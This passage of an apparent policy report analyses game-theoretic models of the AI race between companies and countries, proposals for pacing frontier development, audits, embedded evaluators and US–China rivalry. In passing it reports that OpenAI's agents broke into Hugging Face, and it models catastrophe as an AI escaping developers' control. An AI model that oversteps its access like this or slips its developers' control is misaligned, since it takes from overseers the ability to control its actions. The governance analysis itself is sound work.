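Most decisions at AI companies look more like the repeated game. Anthropic and OpenAI release several models a year, and each can react to what the other did last time. The single-choice model becomes more relevant if a developer believes its next system could settle the race, because the threat of retaliation then no longer deters it. Transparency is therefore most useful while no developer thinks the race is about to end, which is a reason to set it up early.

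### When a warning speeds up a rival

Even a purely protective disclosure can reveal something about a developer's progress to its rivals. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and launched a project to help defenders fix them. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor could also take the announcement as a sign that Anthropic had pulled ahead.

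In Ding's model, a laboratory finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders act, but it also makes a rival suspect that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival may then speed up to catch up. Advanced laboratories would lose the most if that happened, so they stay silent more often.

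In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Warnings still lower the overall chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points, because the defenders' work reduces the risk more than the rival's extra haste increases it.

Ding shows that a laboratory's voluntary warning must reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Otherwise it would not go to the trouble of warning and put up with a faster rival. This is no longer guaranteed when warnings also bring publicity or a subsidy. In Ding's example, when the reward is large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points. If Anthropic's warnings do help to sell its products, as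 the "marketing" remark implies, its choice to publish them is weaker evidence that they make the world safer.

When Ding adds a confidential channel for warning defenders to the first example, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as it did without the channel. An advanced laboratory can now warn defenders privately if it fears that a public warning would make the rival speed up. If the rival sped up after public warnings more often, all the advanced laboratories would warn privately, and the rival would no longer gain from speeding up after public ones.

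There is little direct evidence that safety warnings provoke rivals. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted security researchers access to its models shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but it had started the programme in February, and Ding says public records can't show that the announcement caused the expansion. A clearer case of a company responding to news of progress comes from mathematics and had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

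The rival in Ding's model reacts only once, like the teams in the 2013 model. A laboratory that warns others therefore can't expect warnings in return, so the model probably understates how useful disclosure would be between companies that interact repeatedly.

### What monitoring would have to reveal

The arguments for and against transparency concern somewhat different facts. To sustain pacing, a developer needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the agreed speed, whereas the danger in the single-choice models comes from knowing exactly how close the rival is. An outside evaluator could hide the gap between companies by reporting only whether each was within the limit and keeping test scores and methods private. This would not always work, because two companies that started level and both kept to the agreed speed would know they were still level.

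Such an evaluator would have to see the models that no customer has used and the training runs that produce them. Published test results help little, because they arrive only at the end of the lag that makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as those METR now has at Anthropic. They argue that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because its rival then has less reason to fear that the firm is secretly speeding up.

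The findings also have to reach the rival quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared about three months after the date it assessed, and OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication. Both arrangements could still work for checking risks at one company, but neither was set up to tell a competitor within days that the company had stopped keeping to a common pace. Evaluators would need permission to give the competitor a short answer before they publish their full report.

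More disclosure has drawbacks even when it doesn't provoke anyone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure would encourage developers to adopt better practices and let outsiders notice when they don't follow them. It also warns that details of internal use and safeguards could reveal a company's methods to competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models get around the safeguards. These concerns apply much less to showing everything to a trusted evaluator than to publishing it.

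Safety is the hardest thing to monitor. In the September model, both firms can see exactly where the threshold is, so both know what pace to keep. In reality, no one can yet measure how capable an AI can be before safety research falls behind. Anthropic could not tell clearly whether its models had crossed even the thresholds it set itself. Two companies could therefore report everything honestly and still disagree about whether either was going too fast.

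### Two firms, one known danger

A disagreement about the danger could be enough to end a joint slowdown. If one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second will want to race from a level start, whichever of them is right. Developers differ a lot in how seriously they take catastrophic risk, so such disagreement may be a bigger obstacle than any that Fudenberg and Koh examine.

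The number of firms also matters. Fudenberg and Koh say their July result under perfect observation extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and respond. They prove the September results only for two firms. A third firm that kept racing would continue to endanger everyone and take profit from the two that slowed down, so it could easily undo their arrangement.

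The September model puts the speed of safety progress, g, outside developers' control, but real developers choose it at least partly when they divide staff and computing power. This could make pacing easier than the model suggests, because a company that slows its capability work can raise g by moving people and chips to safety. It could also make pacing harder, because if one company's safety research lets both go faster, each has some reason to let the other pay for it.

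Two other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. In the model, development costs nothing, whereas a real company saves a great deal of money by training fewer large models. The model's firms also care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the public's losses.

Finally, the theory can't predict which equilibrium two firms will reach in the middle range. The heads of several rival companies have said publicly that they would prefer to slow down together, which could help each expect restraint from the others. But such statements require no sacrifice, and a chief executive who intended to race would also have good reason to make one.

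## How much would one developer's restraint, audits or a common rule reduce the risk?

In Gan's model of three competing labs, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if all three race, 57% if one of them almost stops improving its AI models, and 6% if a rule makes all three do so. The scenario is invented, so the comparison between these figures is more useful than any single one.

### When delay makes development safer

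The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan divides the danger during this period into two parts. State hazard comes from keeping a capable model running, so it grows with the number of months the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model that might behave in unexpected ways, so it grows with the amount of capability the labs add. Safety knowledge reduces both:

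hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Delay gives safety knowledge time to grow but adds months of exposure to danger, so it helps only if the knowledge grows fast enough. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and in Gan's scenario even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

At full speed, the hazard over the whole period adds up to 1.39, which gives a 75% risk of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39) ≈ 0.75). Suppose the labs stop improving their models for a year but continue their safety research, then resume at the same pace as before. By Gan's equations, this pause lowers the risk if a month of safety research removes more of the remaining hazard than a month of waiting adds.

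| When the one-year pause starts | Hazard added per month of waiting | Hazard removed per month of learning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 75% |
| At the beginning | 0.002 | 0.119 | 40% |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 0.053 | 0.090 | 67% |
| Three quarters of the way up (month 17) | 0.183 | 0.057 | 90% |

(The monthly figures are for the start of each pause. The 40% is an input, which Gan used to set how fast safety knowledge grows. The 67% and 90% follow from the same equations.)

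An early pause is much better than a late one, because labs that pause late keep a very dangerous model in use while they wait. In the last row, no pause, however long, would help unless the labs also took that model out of use.

In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, he is saying that safety knowledge now grows fast enough for delay to help. The case for going slower depends on that growth rate, which nobody has measured.

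### One lab or all three

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has three companies, an 18-month race and a 75% risk at full speed. He adds several assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months.
- Half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard.
- Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in about three months.
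- Half of the industry's value is a prize that one lab wins, and the rest is divided equally.
- The danger ends when the period does, for example because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors.

The 18 months and the 75% are therefore assumptions. Gan calculates how much a common rule would slow the labs if it set one research share for all of them, at the level that maximised their combined expected payoff. The result is 69 months, with a risk of 5.8%.

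Under that rule, each lab uses only 0.06% of its computing power to make models more capable. But computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end the labs use more than three times as much of it for this research as racing labs do at the start.

The next table shows this limit and two looser ones. Its last column gives the risk if only one lab keeps to the limit and the other two respond as suits them best.

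| Limit on research share | Length if all three keep to it | Risk if all three keep to it | Risk if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labs choose 50%) | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 57% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together, mostly because it no longer creates as much danger itself. If the other two kept racing at 50%, one lab's restraint at 0.06% would lower the risk from 75% to about 61%. They actually slow to 35%, which lowers the risk to 57%.

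Under Gan's formulas, restraint cuts the careful lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. It also lowers that lab's expected payoff by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely, and more than doubles its rivals' expected payoffs. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a credible commitment to go slowly can leave every firm better off.

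Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. In the baseline of Gan's model, they don't react to a small cut by one lab, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up. The earlier calculation, in which one fully careful team reduced the risk from 50% to 12%, was more encouraging, but it assumed that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. In Gan's model, every lab's research is dangerous whether or not that lab wins.

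### Two forces that multiply

A racing lab goes too fast because speed improves its chance of winning the prize and because the lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other labs (the hazard externality).

In the baseline, finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, with 0.25% from getting the money earlier and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize. A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three labs would lower total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, no lab gets ahead and the hazard from all three falls, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

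The contest for the prize thus multiplies the required reduction by 11 and the hazard externality multiplies it by 3, so together they multiply it by 33. The table shows the risk with and without each.

| | Labs ignore the danger to others | Labs count all the danger they add |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed helps to win the prize** | 75% | 33% |
| **The prize is a lottery** | 12% | 6% |

The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them. The contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the same gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

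The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk at full speed is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it is removed before the hazard externality and 20% when it is removed after. Averaged over the two orders, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does. At this level of danger, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

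None of this is evidence that real developers are racing for a prize. Gan assumes labs put 50% of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to match. Real developers might race just as hard because they think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, the model's labs would put more than 50% into research even without a contest.

Still, weakening a strong contest should reduce the risk, even without a limit on speed. When Gan lowers the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, labs cut research from 50% to about 8% and the risk falls to 49%. This reduces the risk more than one lab can by almost stopping. Promises to share enormous profits, like the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied, would also weaken the contest if companies kept them.

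### Spending more on safety

Suppose a regulator makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 46% if the labs kept their research at 50%. But with more safety work required, a month's delay removes less danger, so the labs raise research to 75% and the risk is 53.6%. With both the 25% safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

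The labs' response in the model is probably exaggerated. They put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, which leaves none for customers. This doesn't lower their payoffs, because the model leaves out the revenue they earn along the way. Real developers need that revenue, so compulsory safety spending might work somewhat better in practice than the model's 53.6%. The risk would still be far higher than with a limit on speed in this scenario.

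Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs then speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

### If every lab published everything

One policy in Gan's model slows the labs to the pace of the common rule without imposing a speed limit. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, both forces disappear. All the labs work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research also moves every lab's frontier, so a lab bears the full danger its research adds to its own prospects.

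Real releases fall short of this. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and keeping research private also gives it an advantage, so part of the contest returns. The model also does not account for published findings reaching foreign rivals.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an AI escaping its developers' control. Publishing dangerous capabilities also helps people who want to misuse them, which the model leaves out. Immediate publication would need enforcement as much as a speed limit would, because each lab would gain by reading the others' findings and hiding its own.

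### Rewards and penalties from rivals

Developers might enforce safety on each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add this possibility to their evolutionary model of the race, in which developers copy whoever is doing well, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A safe developer can slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Or it can help a safe rival go faster by sharing knowledge or staff. Either way, it gives up some of its own speed.

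In the earlier race for a large prize, with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe play spread only when the probability of a setback was above 0.78, although developers did better if all were safe whenever it was above 0.33. Suppose a penalty costs the developer that imposes it as much speed as it takes from its target. The formulas then give these thresholds:

| Share of an unsafe rival's speed that the penalty removes | Setback probability above which penalisers displace unsafe developers |
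|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.67 |
| Three quarters | 0.56 |
| All | 0.33 |

A penalty strong enough to stop an unsafe rival also stops the developer that imposes it, so neither wins the prize. The penalty can still work, because penalisers do well when they race each other, while unsafe developers no longer succeed against penalisers.

Penalties backfire when they are easy to impose and very effective but the probability of a setback is below 0.33. Safe developers then displace unsafe ones, even though all developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Like their earlier warning about the innovation zone, this concern applies only if setbacks hurt nobody but the developers.

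Rewards never had this effect in the tests, but they usually worked less well than penalties. A developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives help, so developers that give help stay rare. Rewards worked better than penalties only when they were large and helped the recipient much more than they set back the giver.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

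For AI, the first half of that advice depends on the reward. In this model the reward is extra speed, but in Gan's model a faster lab adds to the danger even if it is careful. Rewarding labs with money or customers would avoid that problem.

### What the proposals of 2026 would change

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies signed in July, called for US support for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

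Amodei went further in September by proposing a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

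The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
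- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

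In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but the 25% example suggests the reduction would be limited. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well audits work. Audits may matter more as preparation for a speed limit, which would be useless without someone inside each company to check compliance.

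In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would come closer to a common rule. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and it would regulate the pace of frontier development more generally.

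BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. One would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days if the company would accept a strict rule for everyone but fears going that far alone. In Gan's baseline, the risk falls by about 1 percentage point if one lab finishes six weeks later, and by about 3 points if all three do.

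The proposal closest to Gan's common rule is a California state bill, SB 27, which came out on 8 December. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and impose a waiting period like Amodei's. Both would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

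The cap would have to be strict to make much difference. In Gan's scenario, cutting research from 50% to 25% delays the end by only about four months and lowers the risk to 66%. Delaying it by a full year requires a cap of 7.7%, which lowers the risk to 47%.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they identify serious weaknesses in it. Developers could avoid the limits by doing their research with models trained on less computing power than the bill's threshold. Independent checks of their figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers might also outsource research to smaller companies that the cap doesn't cover.

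### Objections to a speed limit

Critics commonly suspect that the leading company wants rules that protect its lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture, or bending the rules in its own favour, for advocating AI regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic.

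The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the existing order. But rivals might accept such a rule for the same reason. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, who are not in the lead by Karpf's account, welcomed the September essay. A rule's details are better evidence of capture than who supports it. The California cap would apply only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, so it would burden the leaders and spare most newcomers.

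Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle, since competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly may be breaking it. Amodei conceded in September that some coordination that would help with pacing is legally challenging and will need government support. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards. A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with each other.

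Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Gan's common rule maximises only the labs' own payoffs, so it can't show what pace would be best for society.

The case for delay is strongest for the first year. In Gan's baseline, the first 12 months of delay lower the risk by 28 percentage points, or more than 2 points a month. The next 39 months lower it by another 41 points, or about 1 point a month. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 25% has less to gain, because the common rule would then take about 48 months instead of 18 and lower the risk by 21 points.

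The last objection is that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, but thinks the country has room to slow down if it also restricts exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year, and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Gan's three labs are all domestic, so the 6% figure applies only if nobody outside the rule is racing.

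## How does rivalry between countries change the race between companies?

A government can hold all its own developers to a common rule, but not another country's, so slowing down at home may hand the lead to a foreign rival. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, notes that proposals such as liability and profit-sharing need someone who can compel the racers to comply, and nobody has that authority over states.

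Enmity between countries varies more than enmity between companies, and can be much higher. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, higher enmity alone can make a completely safe race dangerous.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter two countries from racing to AGI. In the model, the country that launches first pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share, S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

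- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Launching first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, the AGI is safe with a probability of 80%, and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Payoff from launching first | Payoff from waiting while the rival launches |
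|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 |

Launching first is always better by 70. But if the harm from a catastrophe is above 350, both countries would be better off if nobody launched, which would give each of them 0. Tan calls the conditions under which countries launch anyway the "suicide region". A more harmful catastrophe makes this region larger because it raises how valuable AGI must be to be worth launching, but doesn't change how valuable it must be for countries to race for it.

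Tan concludes that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but their comparison does not depend on how bad a catastrophe would be.

A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Launching first would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the country counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, this raises the advantage of launching first from 70 to 170. Greater worry about catastrophe would therefore give such a country more reason to hurry.

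### When the size of a catastrophe matters again

The cancellation works only if the danger is the same whether a country launches or waits, which is roughly true when a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system. But if the rival needs more time, waiting delays the first launch, and in Tan's model more research time makes AGI safer.

Suppose waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, launching first is still slightly better, with an expected payoff of −130 against −150 for waiting. If the loss is 2,000, waiting is better, at −300 against −330. Any loss above 1,400 would deter a launch.

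Tan partly agrees, saying that the leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from launching. Tan's model also gives a different result for a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Tan's result for AI therefore fits the last moments of a close race much better than the years leading up to them. In the 2013 model, where teams choose how safe their own AI is, a worse catastrophe makes them more careful.

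A warning shot would probably also change countries' estimates of π, since an accident is evidence of how likely AI is to fail. Lower confidence in safety discourages racing in Tan's model, but not by much. If both countries' estimates fell from 80% to 40%, the minimum value of AGI at which they race would rise from 12.5 to 25. If AGI were worth 100, they would keep racing until their estimates fell below 10%.

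An accident that discredited only one country's safety work could have a larger effect. If that country then thought its own AGI had a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's had an 80% chance, the prospect of losing more than 600 in a catastrophe would deter it from launching first. OpenAI's slowdown after its agents broke into Hugging Face shows that a small disaster can change a company's behaviour for some weeks. This is weak evidence about governments, which may be less willing to admit that a rival is safer.

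Tan expects a warning shot to help if it leads to new rules, such as liability for unsafe launches or a guaranteed share of the benefits for the follower. That share might have to be very large. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 in the example, the follower would need about 49% of the benefits to ensure that countries launch only when launching is good for both together.

### Is a country more dangerous when it is behind?

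Tan considers two equally capable countries. Stafford and colleagues study a race in which one state may be behind and both can wait until they understand the technology better.

Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A version at the limit of the state's knowledge is more likely than a simpler one to win the race, but also to cause a catastrophe. At level 3 the technology is safe. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by e, the enmity between the states.

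Suppose two equally advanced states are racing, and losing to the rival is e times as bad as a catastrophe. If both wait for the safe version, each loses half the time, so its expected loss is e/2. Deploying a simpler version now would end the race with probability p but cause a catastrophe with probability d. This reduces the expected loss from the rival winning by ep/2 and adds an expected loss of d from catastrophe, so states take the risk if ep is greater than 2d.

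A state that is behind creates more danger by deploying an AI system, because even the simplest version is at the limit of what that state knows how to build. But it also has more to gain from a gamble, because it will probably lose if it waits.

The next table gives the risk of catastrophe by the paper's rules when p is 14%. A version that a state understands well has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, and one at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance. (Progress is slow, with a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level. The most powerful version available at level 2 ends the race 25% of the time.)

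| Enmity | One state at level 2, the other at level 1 | Both states at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the trailing state deploys an AI that is nearly four times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to win. If the state caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful AI with only a 1% risk of catastrophe, so closing the gap makes the race much safer.

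At an enmity of 0.15, closing the gap between two states makes catastrophe more likely, because a state that is clearly ahead can wait for the safe version, while evenly matched states both take risks. At 0.5 the gap hardly matters, because the leader takes the same risk whether or not it is clearly ahead.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state too far behind to win by gambling doesn't try. A little help could therefore lead such a state to gamble. Similarly, restricting China's chip supply could lead China to give up on a dangerous technology or to deploy one early out of desperation, depending on how far behind it ended up. Stafford and colleagues advise against using the model to argue for widening or narrowing gaps in general. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, since it never raises the risk in their model.

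Safety research has mixed effects here, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, while one state is ahead, the states avoid using their most powerful versions if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, the states always use these versions, and the overall risk rises.

### Slowing down while a foreign rival races

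*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier model of domestic labs to two countries. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. The scenario is again invented, and it assumes a 75% risk from the leader's AI at full speed.

The table shows what happens when the leader adopts various policies and the follower keeps racing.

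| Leader's policy | Risk from leader's AI | Risk from follower's AI | Global risk | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Limit the hazard in any month (risk ceiling) | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research (lag rule) | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Put 5% of computing power into research and 25% into safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
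| Pause for 12 months but continue safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |

(The risks from the two countries may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

When the follower is racing, the risk ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag rule raises it to 87%. Both look helpful if one ignores the follower, because they lower the risk posed by the leader's AI from 75% to 65% with the ceiling and 68% with the lag rule.

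The rise occurs because both rules slow the leader mostly late in the race, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then has systems almost as capable as the leader's but knows less about making them safe. In a full-speed race, the leader finishes before the follower's systems become that dangerous. A fixed limit on research reduces this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period.

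The increase also depends on assuming that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's. If each country's danger lasts until it finishes its own AI, the risk is 99% with a race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the lag rule. Neither rule then increases the risk or reduces it much. The lag rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, so its performance against a foreign rival deserves more study before a country relies on it alone.

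The strict common rule that lowered the risk to 6% among domestic labs also fails between rival countries, because the follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months. But the leader can still slow down somewhat. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so a pause by the leader also slows the follower. A six-month lead therefore allows a 12-month pause.

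### How long could an agreement last?

If both countries paused for 24 months and continued their safety research, the global risk would fall to 7%, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger lasted until both finished, the risk would be 79%.

Each country could also cheat during the pause by developing AI in secret, and cheating becomes easier over time because computing power keeps growing. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Its rival would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

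In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1 from cheating if its rival finds out in time. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, keeping the chance that high takes more intensive inspections. After about 19 months, the inspections would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. If they cost twice as much, it could not start.

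Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The more useful result is that an inspection system that is adequate when a pause begins may not be a year later. Countries with more equal computing power also have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start at the original inspection cost.

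### The US–China argument

*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He also wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. He asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

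President Trump put the case for racing more simply the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that the United States and China each want to stop the other from controlling a technology they depend on. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Gan's model shows why this is difficult. Chip restrictions lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up, which makes cheating easier to deter, but China has little reason to sign an agreement designed to keep it behind.

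It is also unclear how much an American slowdown would help China. A few days before Amodei's essay, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. If the agencies are right that Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, slower progress in the United States would slow China too, though a pause would still give China time to catch up.

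Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race with China may be based on a misreading of China's priorities and is undermining international cooperation. China could want useful AI throughout its economy without racing to build a superintelligence, but that would not make it willing to slow down.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

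These are the views of advisers and researchers, so they don't show what the Chinese government would accept. They also leave some room for agreement. Gao supported restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted compulsory reporting of incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set. Anthropic has said something similar about its own thresholds.

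After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both is unclear, and that senior officials apparently held no follow-up meeting in November. Gong suggested that the countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. This would be much easier than agreeing on a pause, and it would give each side some practice in checking what the other reports.

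### Deterrence by sabotage

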